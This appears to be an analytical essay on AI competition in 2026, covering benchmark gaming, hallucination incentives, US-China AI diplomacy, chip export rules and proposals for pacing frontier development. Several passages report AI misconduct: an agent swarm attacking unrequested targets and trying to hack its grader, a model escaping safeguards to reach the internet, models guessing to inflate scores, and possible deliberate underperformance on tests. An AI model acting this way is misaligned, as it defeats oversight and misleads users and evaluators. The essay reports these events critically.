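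A company can sometimes rise in a ranking without improving its model. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site had allowed a small group of companies to test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. Even identical models get different scores by chance, so a company that enters several and publishes only the highest score will look better than one that enters a single model. In the study's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a real lead of 100 points means people prefer the higher-rated model's answers about 64% of the time. Experiments on the site itself confirmed that entering several versions raises the best score.

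Selective publication misleads buyers without making the product worse, but training models to win users' votes may make it worse. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that rankings based on these votes seem to measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users rather than how well a model handles long, consequential tasks. Developers who train for the votes do roughly what El and Zou did, but with real people as the audience.

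Companies also present other test results in flattering ways. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI learns new skills. That score relied on special software around the model, and with the test's standard software the model scored 62.7% (Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). The higher figure may fairly describe what the model can do with good tools, but it can't be fairly compared with the score of a rival that used the standard software. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi complains that Google compared its Argon model sometimes with one predecessor and sometimes with another, so that Argon always won, and he considers Google's figures on flattery the clearest case.

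### Paying models to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argued that ordinary tests lead models to make things up. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing and may gain a point.

Suppose a model can correctly answer 600 of 1,000 test questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers "I don't know" to the others, it scores 600. Guessing would raise the developer's score to 700 but give the user 300 false answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would lower the score to 400, and a model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues therefore wanted testers to change how the dominant tests award points, because adding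 a few separate honesty tests would leave the main incentive to guess in place.

Users often cannot tell when a model is guessing. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that, on a test that included questions with key information missing, 75% of models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Answers without one were wrong 40% of the time.

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a test that deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. *AA-Omniscience* also reports a "hallucination rate", defined as the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are false.

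| Model | Developer | Date of result | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | September 2026 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |

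Artificial Analysis revised the test during the autumn, so small changes between dates mean little. But the differences between companies are large enough to affect which model ranks higher. Under Artificial Analysis's scoring, Carbon got 54 and Opus 5.5 got 48. Together with the rates above, these scores imply that Carbon answered about 59% of all questions correctly and under 5% wrongly, while Opus answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly, so Opus would rank above Carbon if the test counted only correct answers.

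Google's rate fell sharply after Artificial Analysis added the new test to its main index in early 2026. The ranking may have pushed Google to train its models to admit ignorance, though Google may also have been responding to customers. OpenAI's record suggests that understanding the problem is not enough to fix it, since the company was still selling a model with a rate of 92% a year after its researchers published their argument.

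### What users gain from competition

AI companies can now advertise reliability. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) suggested that a low hallucination score could be a significant selling point with governments and institutions. Independent testers help by showing buyers how reliable a model is, which is otherwise hard to see. Artificial Analysis now also rates models on whether they acknowledge uncertainty and avoid flattery.

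Competition has also lowered some prices. Google launched Argon at an introductory price of $2 per million tokens (units of text) of input and $10 per million of output, a fifth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Astra, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. The next month OpenAI cut Astra's price by 20% when it released version 6.2 (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026)). But prices sometimes rise, and GPT-6 Astra had cost two and a half times as much per token as its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) still found that it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task.

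Users who dislike ads in ChatGPT can also pay for a plan without them or switch to Claude, which Stands' *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT* describes as staying ad-free.

### A developer that made its model worse at something

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot gave up some performance to prevent harm to people who were not its customers. It removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training while trying to preserve the model's general coding skills. On Moonshot's own hacking test, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these precautions (The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The precaution matters more for an open-weight model because the developer cannot withdraw the files or monitor their use after people download them.

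Moonshot gave up little by filtering the model, which was still better at hacking than its predecessor, according to The Indian Express. Most customers want a model that writes code and have little use for one that breaks into other people's computers. Moonshot may also have been preparing for regulation, since China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools the week before.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, it could release models with more hacking ability once others had built models at least as capable.

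### Would more capable models serve people better?

Two models of similar ability can differ widely in how often they guess. Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index, but Engadget reports that on the same version of the guessing test, Argon's rate was 15% and Astra's was 54%. This suggests that guessing depends more on what developers train a model to do than on how capable it is.

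A more capable model may also be better at earning a high rating without doing what the user wants. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly and poor at working out what the user meant. This is one blogger's reading of early reactions, which he says were mostly negative. When Altman announced the model, he said OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritize this in its next releases. That could mean models that understand people better or models that please them more, as the withdrawn version of GPT-4o did.

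Capable AI could help buyers too. El and Zou expect that people may one day send AI agents to shop for them, and that these agents would deal with sellers' models. A buyer's agent that looked up the manufacturer's specifications would catch the false claim about silicone, so sellers would have less to gain by lying. But if the agent judged only the wording of the pitch, the seller's model could learn which wording persuaded it, as El and Zou's models did with their simulated customers.

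## How have governments behaved as AI became more powerful?

Governments decide which chips AI companies may buy and where they may build, and they compete with each other for wealth and military power. In 2026, U.S. President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met three times and discussed AI each time. Their governments became more willing to talk about AI's dangers, but the United States also tightened its controls on the chips that China wants.

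### Three summits

Talks between the United States and China in Geneva in 2024 went badly. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its limits on chip exports. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) thought new talks had a better chance because China had begun to invest more in safety. For example, the Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks.

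Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and China used much the same phrase. But according to Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026), the two governments meant different things by it, with Washington presenting the summit as a set of deals and Beijing presenting it as a doctrine. A few days later, China's foreign ministry said the presidents had also agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

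On 12 September, before Xi's return visit, Amodei published an essay proposing pacing for AI. Two days later, Trump dismissed calls to slow down, saying that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back (The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026)).

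The newspaper's suspicion had some basis, because Amodei had also urged the United States to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms expert quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), said that AI companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". A leader will find it hard to propose a general slowdown without sounding as if it wants to protect its lead.

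Xi and Trump still agreed in Washington later that month to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue on AI, with the next meeting due by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

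At the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. He and Trump agreed to draw up an action plan for the countries' overall relationship (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Back in Washington the next day, Trump said that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but he gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). At the meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that week, he had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

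### A rule about rented chips

Days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, released a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still use the same chips in a data centre elsewhere, such as Malaysia.

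Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will give a company from China, or certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. The limit is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is less than a three-thousandth of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China can use, so the rule covers much more than the largest projects.

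The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected to the rule, but the meeting went ahead (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

The United States also loosened some controls. In January the bureau had made it easier to sell China the H200, an older Nvidia chip, by considering each application instead of presuming it would refuse (BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). The government also stood to take a share of the proceeds, because the chips had to pass through the United States for laboratory tests and would presumably incur a 25% tariff there, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

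The presidents do not appear to have signed anything about AI at any of the three summits. The measures with legal force are American regulations on trade in chips.

| Measure | How it became public | What has followed |
|---|---|---|
| Easier sales of H200 chips to China | American regulation, January | In force, but Chinese companies have ordered few |
| Government dialogue on AI | Chinese statement in May, American statement in September | Officials talked before the September summit and planned to meet again by November |
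| Channel for AI incidents | Statements by both governments, September | No public account of which incidents it covers |
| Limits on renting chips abroad | American regulation, November | In force, but existing providers have 90 days to get a licence |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's remarks to reporters, November | No published details |
| Human involvement in major military operations | American television interview, November | No written text and no published way to check |

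### Agreeing on one danger

The last item in the table came from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person being involved. He added that "there's nothing to do with competition" in such an agreement, and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

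Bessent's position is consistent because rivals can still want to avoid a war that neither chose. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building nuclear missiles for decades.

The promise to keep a person involved in major operations is also easy to honour. Such operations usually take days or weeks to prepare, so waiting a few minutes for a president's approval adds little delay, and a war started by a machine's mistake would hurt both sides. Each state therefore has reason to keep a person involved whatever the other does. This is harder in defence against incoming missiles or drones, where a few seconds can decide the result. Because the promise covers only "major" operations, it may exclude the cases in which a state would be most tempted to let a machine decide.

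The promise would also do little if the person just approved what the machine recommended. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him and notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence".) Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but not military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

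### A warning in the Party's journal

*AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, argued that Beijing is more immediately worried that people will use AI to tear society apart than that AI will kill everybody.

In November, however, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a much starker warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of self-improvement) AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also warned that military AI shortens the time for decisions, so a machine's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict. Liao has a very similar worry about China's own army.

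Qing Yuan concluded that no country can manage these dangers alone, but blamed "individual countries" for making cooperation harder by imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. The essay recommended starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, to build trust. That might work if the dangers grow slowly, but if they grow as fast as Qing Yuan fears, governments could run out of time before they reach the more sensitive subjects.

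Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described an essay in a Chinese journal as the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports his judgement but adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

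Gao Wen, who sits on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong. He said that development comes first, and that restrictions should apply only to systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals (SIA.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report). A government could accept both Gao's view and Qing Yuan's, taking the danger seriously while still trying to catch up.

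### Pressure from inside

A state's behaviour also depends on which groups within it gain. Military planners have the most direct reason to keep racing, because they must prepare for a rival's best weapons whatever its intentions. Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, cites foreign reports that American forces used generative AI to pick targets in operations against Iran. He contrasts this with the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and sees a deep conflict within the American government over who controls AI.

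Companies use the rivalry with China to argue for policies they want, though their fear of China may also be sincere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that OpenAI warned the US government in 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". That year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters said the country needed the ban to avoid losing to China, but it never became law.

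Chip sellers have a different interest. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy, wanted to keep selling to China. (China's foreign ministry calls the spying claim slander.) The writer Kaiser Kuo observes in The Big Picture's *Chips, spies and a lame duck* that supporters of closed models, like Amodei, are usually more hostile to China than supporters of open-weight models, like Huang.

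The American government was divided too. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, favoured chip sales, while Bessent was more hawkish. Lutnick's department issued the November rule, but according to the press release by BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The law firm WilmerHale took that unusual wording as a sign of the split (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). American policy therefore depended on which group had won the latest argument.

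Trade can give governments a reason for restraint. Trump told Xi that he wanted China to buy more from American farmers. A consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* thought a farm deal could help Trump in agricultural states after his party's losses in the midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027.

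AI was a newly prominent issue in the 2026 midterm elections. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Trump responded by urging communities to make the companies pay instead of shutting them out. He said that somebody else would build data centres if the United States did not.

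These voters had good reason to weigh the benefits and harms of data centres differently from Trump. A town near a new data centre gets the noise and perhaps higher electricity bills, but only a tiny share of any benefit from beating China. Its residents may oppose a data centre without having any view about AI safety, and the company may build in the next county instead. The votes are therefore evidence that politics can slow the race, but not that most voters want to slow it to make AI safer.

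The results for Congress may matter more. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside local contests, but that industry-funded campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. It also judged that strong AI laws had become much more likely, though they would need Trump's signature. Some Democrats want to go much further. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027.

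### Is China running the same race?

Two states are in a race only if they share a goal and each wants to reach it first. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning that its government and companies did not put AGI at the centre of their plans. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, places Chinese AI in a longer history of using science to develop the economy and strengthen the state. In August 2025 the Chinese government set a target of over 90% penetration for AI devices and agents by 2030, which is a goal for using AI rather than inventing it.

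Chinese companies also compete in ways that encourage wide use of AI. In an analysis Qi quotes, JPMorgan found that the United States still led in capability while China competed aggressively on cost, openness and distribution. A country that wants AI in every factory has good reason to prefer a cheap model that anyone can download over a slightly better but expensive one.

But this evidence is getting weaker. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". He thinks Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Companies and the state may also want different things, and a policy of wide AI use would not stop a laboratory from pursuing AGI.

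Even if China is not racing, American officials may act as if it were. Qian argues that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture. She thinks anxiety about China could turn "get ahead first" into a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even when nobody is racing, because it makes dialogue harder and can start a real race. The two-firm race in which each firm would lose 200 in a disaster shows how talk could start one. In that race, being careful is the better choice only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. If two states are in the same position and each puts that chance at 70%, both will be careful. If speeches about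 winning then lower each state's estimate to 60%, both will go fast, although neither state's technology or aims have changed.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the same speeches would make no difference, since each side would go fast anyway. The argument that race talk creates the race is therefore strongest if mutual caution would otherwise be stable. The reactions to Amodei's essay suggest that distrust affects how each side interprets what the other says, but they do not show that distrust caused the competition. Governments that already intend to race will also talk about racing, so the talk alone does not show that it caused the race.

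### Does a race justify dropping safety rules?

Abiri, a law professor in China, sets aside whether there is a race and asks whether a state that wants to win should drop its safety rules. He argues that this makes sense only if the lead it gains lasts, the rules slow innovation, and the extra speed makes the country safer on balance. He thinks all three are false. If he is right, a state does better to keep its rules whatever its rival does.

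His evidence against a lasting lead is that the gap in test performance between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That is reasonable evidence about today's models, but the point may not hold once AI speeds up its own development. On innovation, he notes that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry, but an exhaust standard is a poor guide to the effects of a rule that delays a new AI model by six months.

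Abiri is most convincing about safety. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, for example, makes it harder to build a biological weapon but does not slow the training of an AI model. A government that dropped such checks to beat China would endanger its own people without speeding up its AI development.

People who want the United States to stay ahead reply that coming second would be worse than taking some risks, because an authoritarian government might build the most powerful technology in history if America slowed down and China did not. Kuo says hawks fear that China would use AI to disable American infrastructure and build superweapons. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

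This reply can hold even if China is not aiming at AGI now, because a government that reached AGI while trying to make its factories cheaper to run could still use it against its enemies. It can also hold if Chinese leaders are not unusually aggressive, since each side can see its own lead as a defence and the other's as a threat, much as Hobbes described.

80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice and publishes research on AI risk, accepts much of the worry but doubts that it rules out slowing down. It argues that Chinese companies could not keep up without American help, and estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power. If so, controls on chips could give American companies time to be more careful without falling behind.

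The same controls give China more reason to distrust American talk of safety and to make its own chips. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect further restrictions to speed up China's self-sufficiency, and Trump conceded that if America will not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind. The United States could use those years to be more careful, but when Bessent defended the November rule, he spoke of keeping the American lead.

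## Can rivals agree to slow down, and can AI help them?

Bessent wanted to protect the American lead in AI, but many of the people building it had already asked his government for help in slowing down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and asked the United States to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing it. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among those who signed.

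The signatories wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the statement's signatories wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. People could therefore sign without being sure that a slowdown would ever be needed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, but this committed them to nothing. The statement is good evidence that people at rival companies share a fear, but not that their employers would give anything up because of it.

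### From a statement to a delay

In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in a serious accident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI model host Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the software that graded their work. Amodei thought that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

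He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

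Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He did not ask them to stop competing, and the leader would stay ahead if everyone slowed down equally.

Altman agreed the same day that AI needed pacing and promised outside evaluators "employee level" access to OpenAI. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Of the three, only Altman made a specific commitment.

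On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said that no accident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks and longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. If a new model advanced the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and that Amodei called these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

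The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also wrote that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Because that delay followed an accident, it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would slow down as a precaution.

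### How much did six weeks achieve?

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay has a median effect of 2 to 3 days on when dangerous capabilities arrive. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

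Both men could be right, because a delay can use up a good part of a company's lead while barely postponing the danger. Anthropic is postponing one training run but continuing its other research, so it can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November, while its rivals can keep training. Similarly, one lab's restraint achieves little in Gan's model of a race between three labs.

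Lifland expects more from waiting periods, because they apply again with each new model. His estimates assume that these waiting periods continue the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Wait before a new model may help to build better ones | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
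| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposed law) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even then, the wait would delay the automation of AI research by much less than the "year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

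Customers saw no slowdown that autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Companies prepare models months in advance, so these releases are not evidence that anyone took advantage of Anthropic's delay.

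Investors did not seem to mind the delay either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy shares, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the essay.

### How much could the evaluators see?

Anthropic announced in October that it had let a team from METR, an outside evaluator, work inside the company. METR later estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Six METR employees got company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic could not veto their findings, but it could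 require narrow redactions, which METR could challenge in public.

Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, got less access. Anthropic requires evaluators in the lowest of its three tiers to get approval before publishing. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

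OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations can see unreleased versions of models, source code and training data, but only "based on what each evaluation needs" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). One of the four, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the limits on its work.

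*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (MPR News, 2026) calls OpenAI's safety programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to let them in.

The episode gives some support to Amodei's idea of a race to the top, since OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within a day. But competition also gave both companies reasons to limit the promise. They granted evaluators less access than an employee has, partly because even a company with nothing shameful to hide has secrets that a competitor could use. Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

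### Checking a slowdown

Outsiders could not independently confirm Anthropic's training delay. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew the original start date and only Anthropic will decide when its safety work is good enough. The delay is probably real, because the company had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage of its usual work. Another replied that an insider would expose a fake pause.

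The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because it exempts safety research and the company decides which research counts. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require each company to spend, say, 70% of its computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research, and to publish nearly everything the safety share produces. An auditor would not have to judge which research was really about safety, because a company that used the safety share to make its models more capable would be giving the results to its rivals.

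Auditors with access to a company's systems could check how it used its computing power, and employees could report cheating. But companies may be reluctant to use their best methods in research they have to publish, which could make the safety work less relevant. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes starting with about 5% of computing power and allowing some redactions.

A limit on capability would also require a way to measure it. Nathan Lambert, an AI writer, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking how well its models predict text before further training. Companies might train their models to do badly on any official test, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this by training a model on the tested skills and seeing how much it improves.

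### Would an agreement be legal, and who would join?

Even if companies could check each other's conduct, competition law could stop them from agreeing to slow down. American law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among the leading AI companies to delay better products could look like one. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

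An agreement to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. An agreement on AI safety tests would probably be easier to defend than one on release dates. Companies can also slow down separately, or ask Congress to make them all slow down, since obeying the same law does not make them a cartel.

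An American law would still not bind China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

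An American slowdown might also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new methods to steal. But that effect shrinks if Chinese companies rely more on their own research.

The AI Futures Project's preferred plan is a US-China pause of a couple of years, with elaborate measures against cheating. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that to benefit from growth and abundance, "you need to avoid the risks involved". He sees abundance as a reason to cooperate, since both countries could become much richer by spreading the AI they already have. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set politics and greed aside. This is a little unfair, because a state could accept such a pause out of self-interest if it feared a disaster enough and could verify that its rival had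 stopped.

A company might also refuse to stop because it trusts itself more than its rivals. One of StanislavKrym's commenters gives the example of a developer that thinks a fast race has an 80% chance of going well if it wins and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would look irresponsible to that developer. But every company can believe this about itself, so several could race even if they all thought a joint slowdown would be safer still.

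### What a law changes

A law can change the payoffs for every company at once. In the two-firm race where each firm would lose 100 in a disaster, both firms go fast and each can expect 20, although each would get 42.5 if both were careful. Suppose a government fines any firm that goes fast. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, and the table shows what happens as it increases.

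| Expected fine | Both careful | Fast against careful | Careful against fast | Both fast | Greed | Fear | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 47 | 2 | 20 | 4.5 | 18 | Both fast |
| 10 | 42.5 | 37 | 2 | 10 | −5.5 | 8 | Both careful, or both fast |
| 20 | 42.5 | 27 | 2 | 0 | −15.5 | −2 | Both careful |

A small fine removes the incentive to overtake a careful rival, but a firm still goes fast if it expects its rival to. Once the expected fine passes 18, a firm does better by being careful whatever its rival does. If inspectors catch only half the offenders, the actual fine has to be above 36.

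Both firms are better off under the larger fine, because each gets 42.5 instead of 20 and neither has to pay it. A company can therefore have a selfish reason to ask for a law that binds it, as long as the law also binds its rivals. Amodei wants compulsory rules because he thinks one company that refused to comply could endanger everyone.

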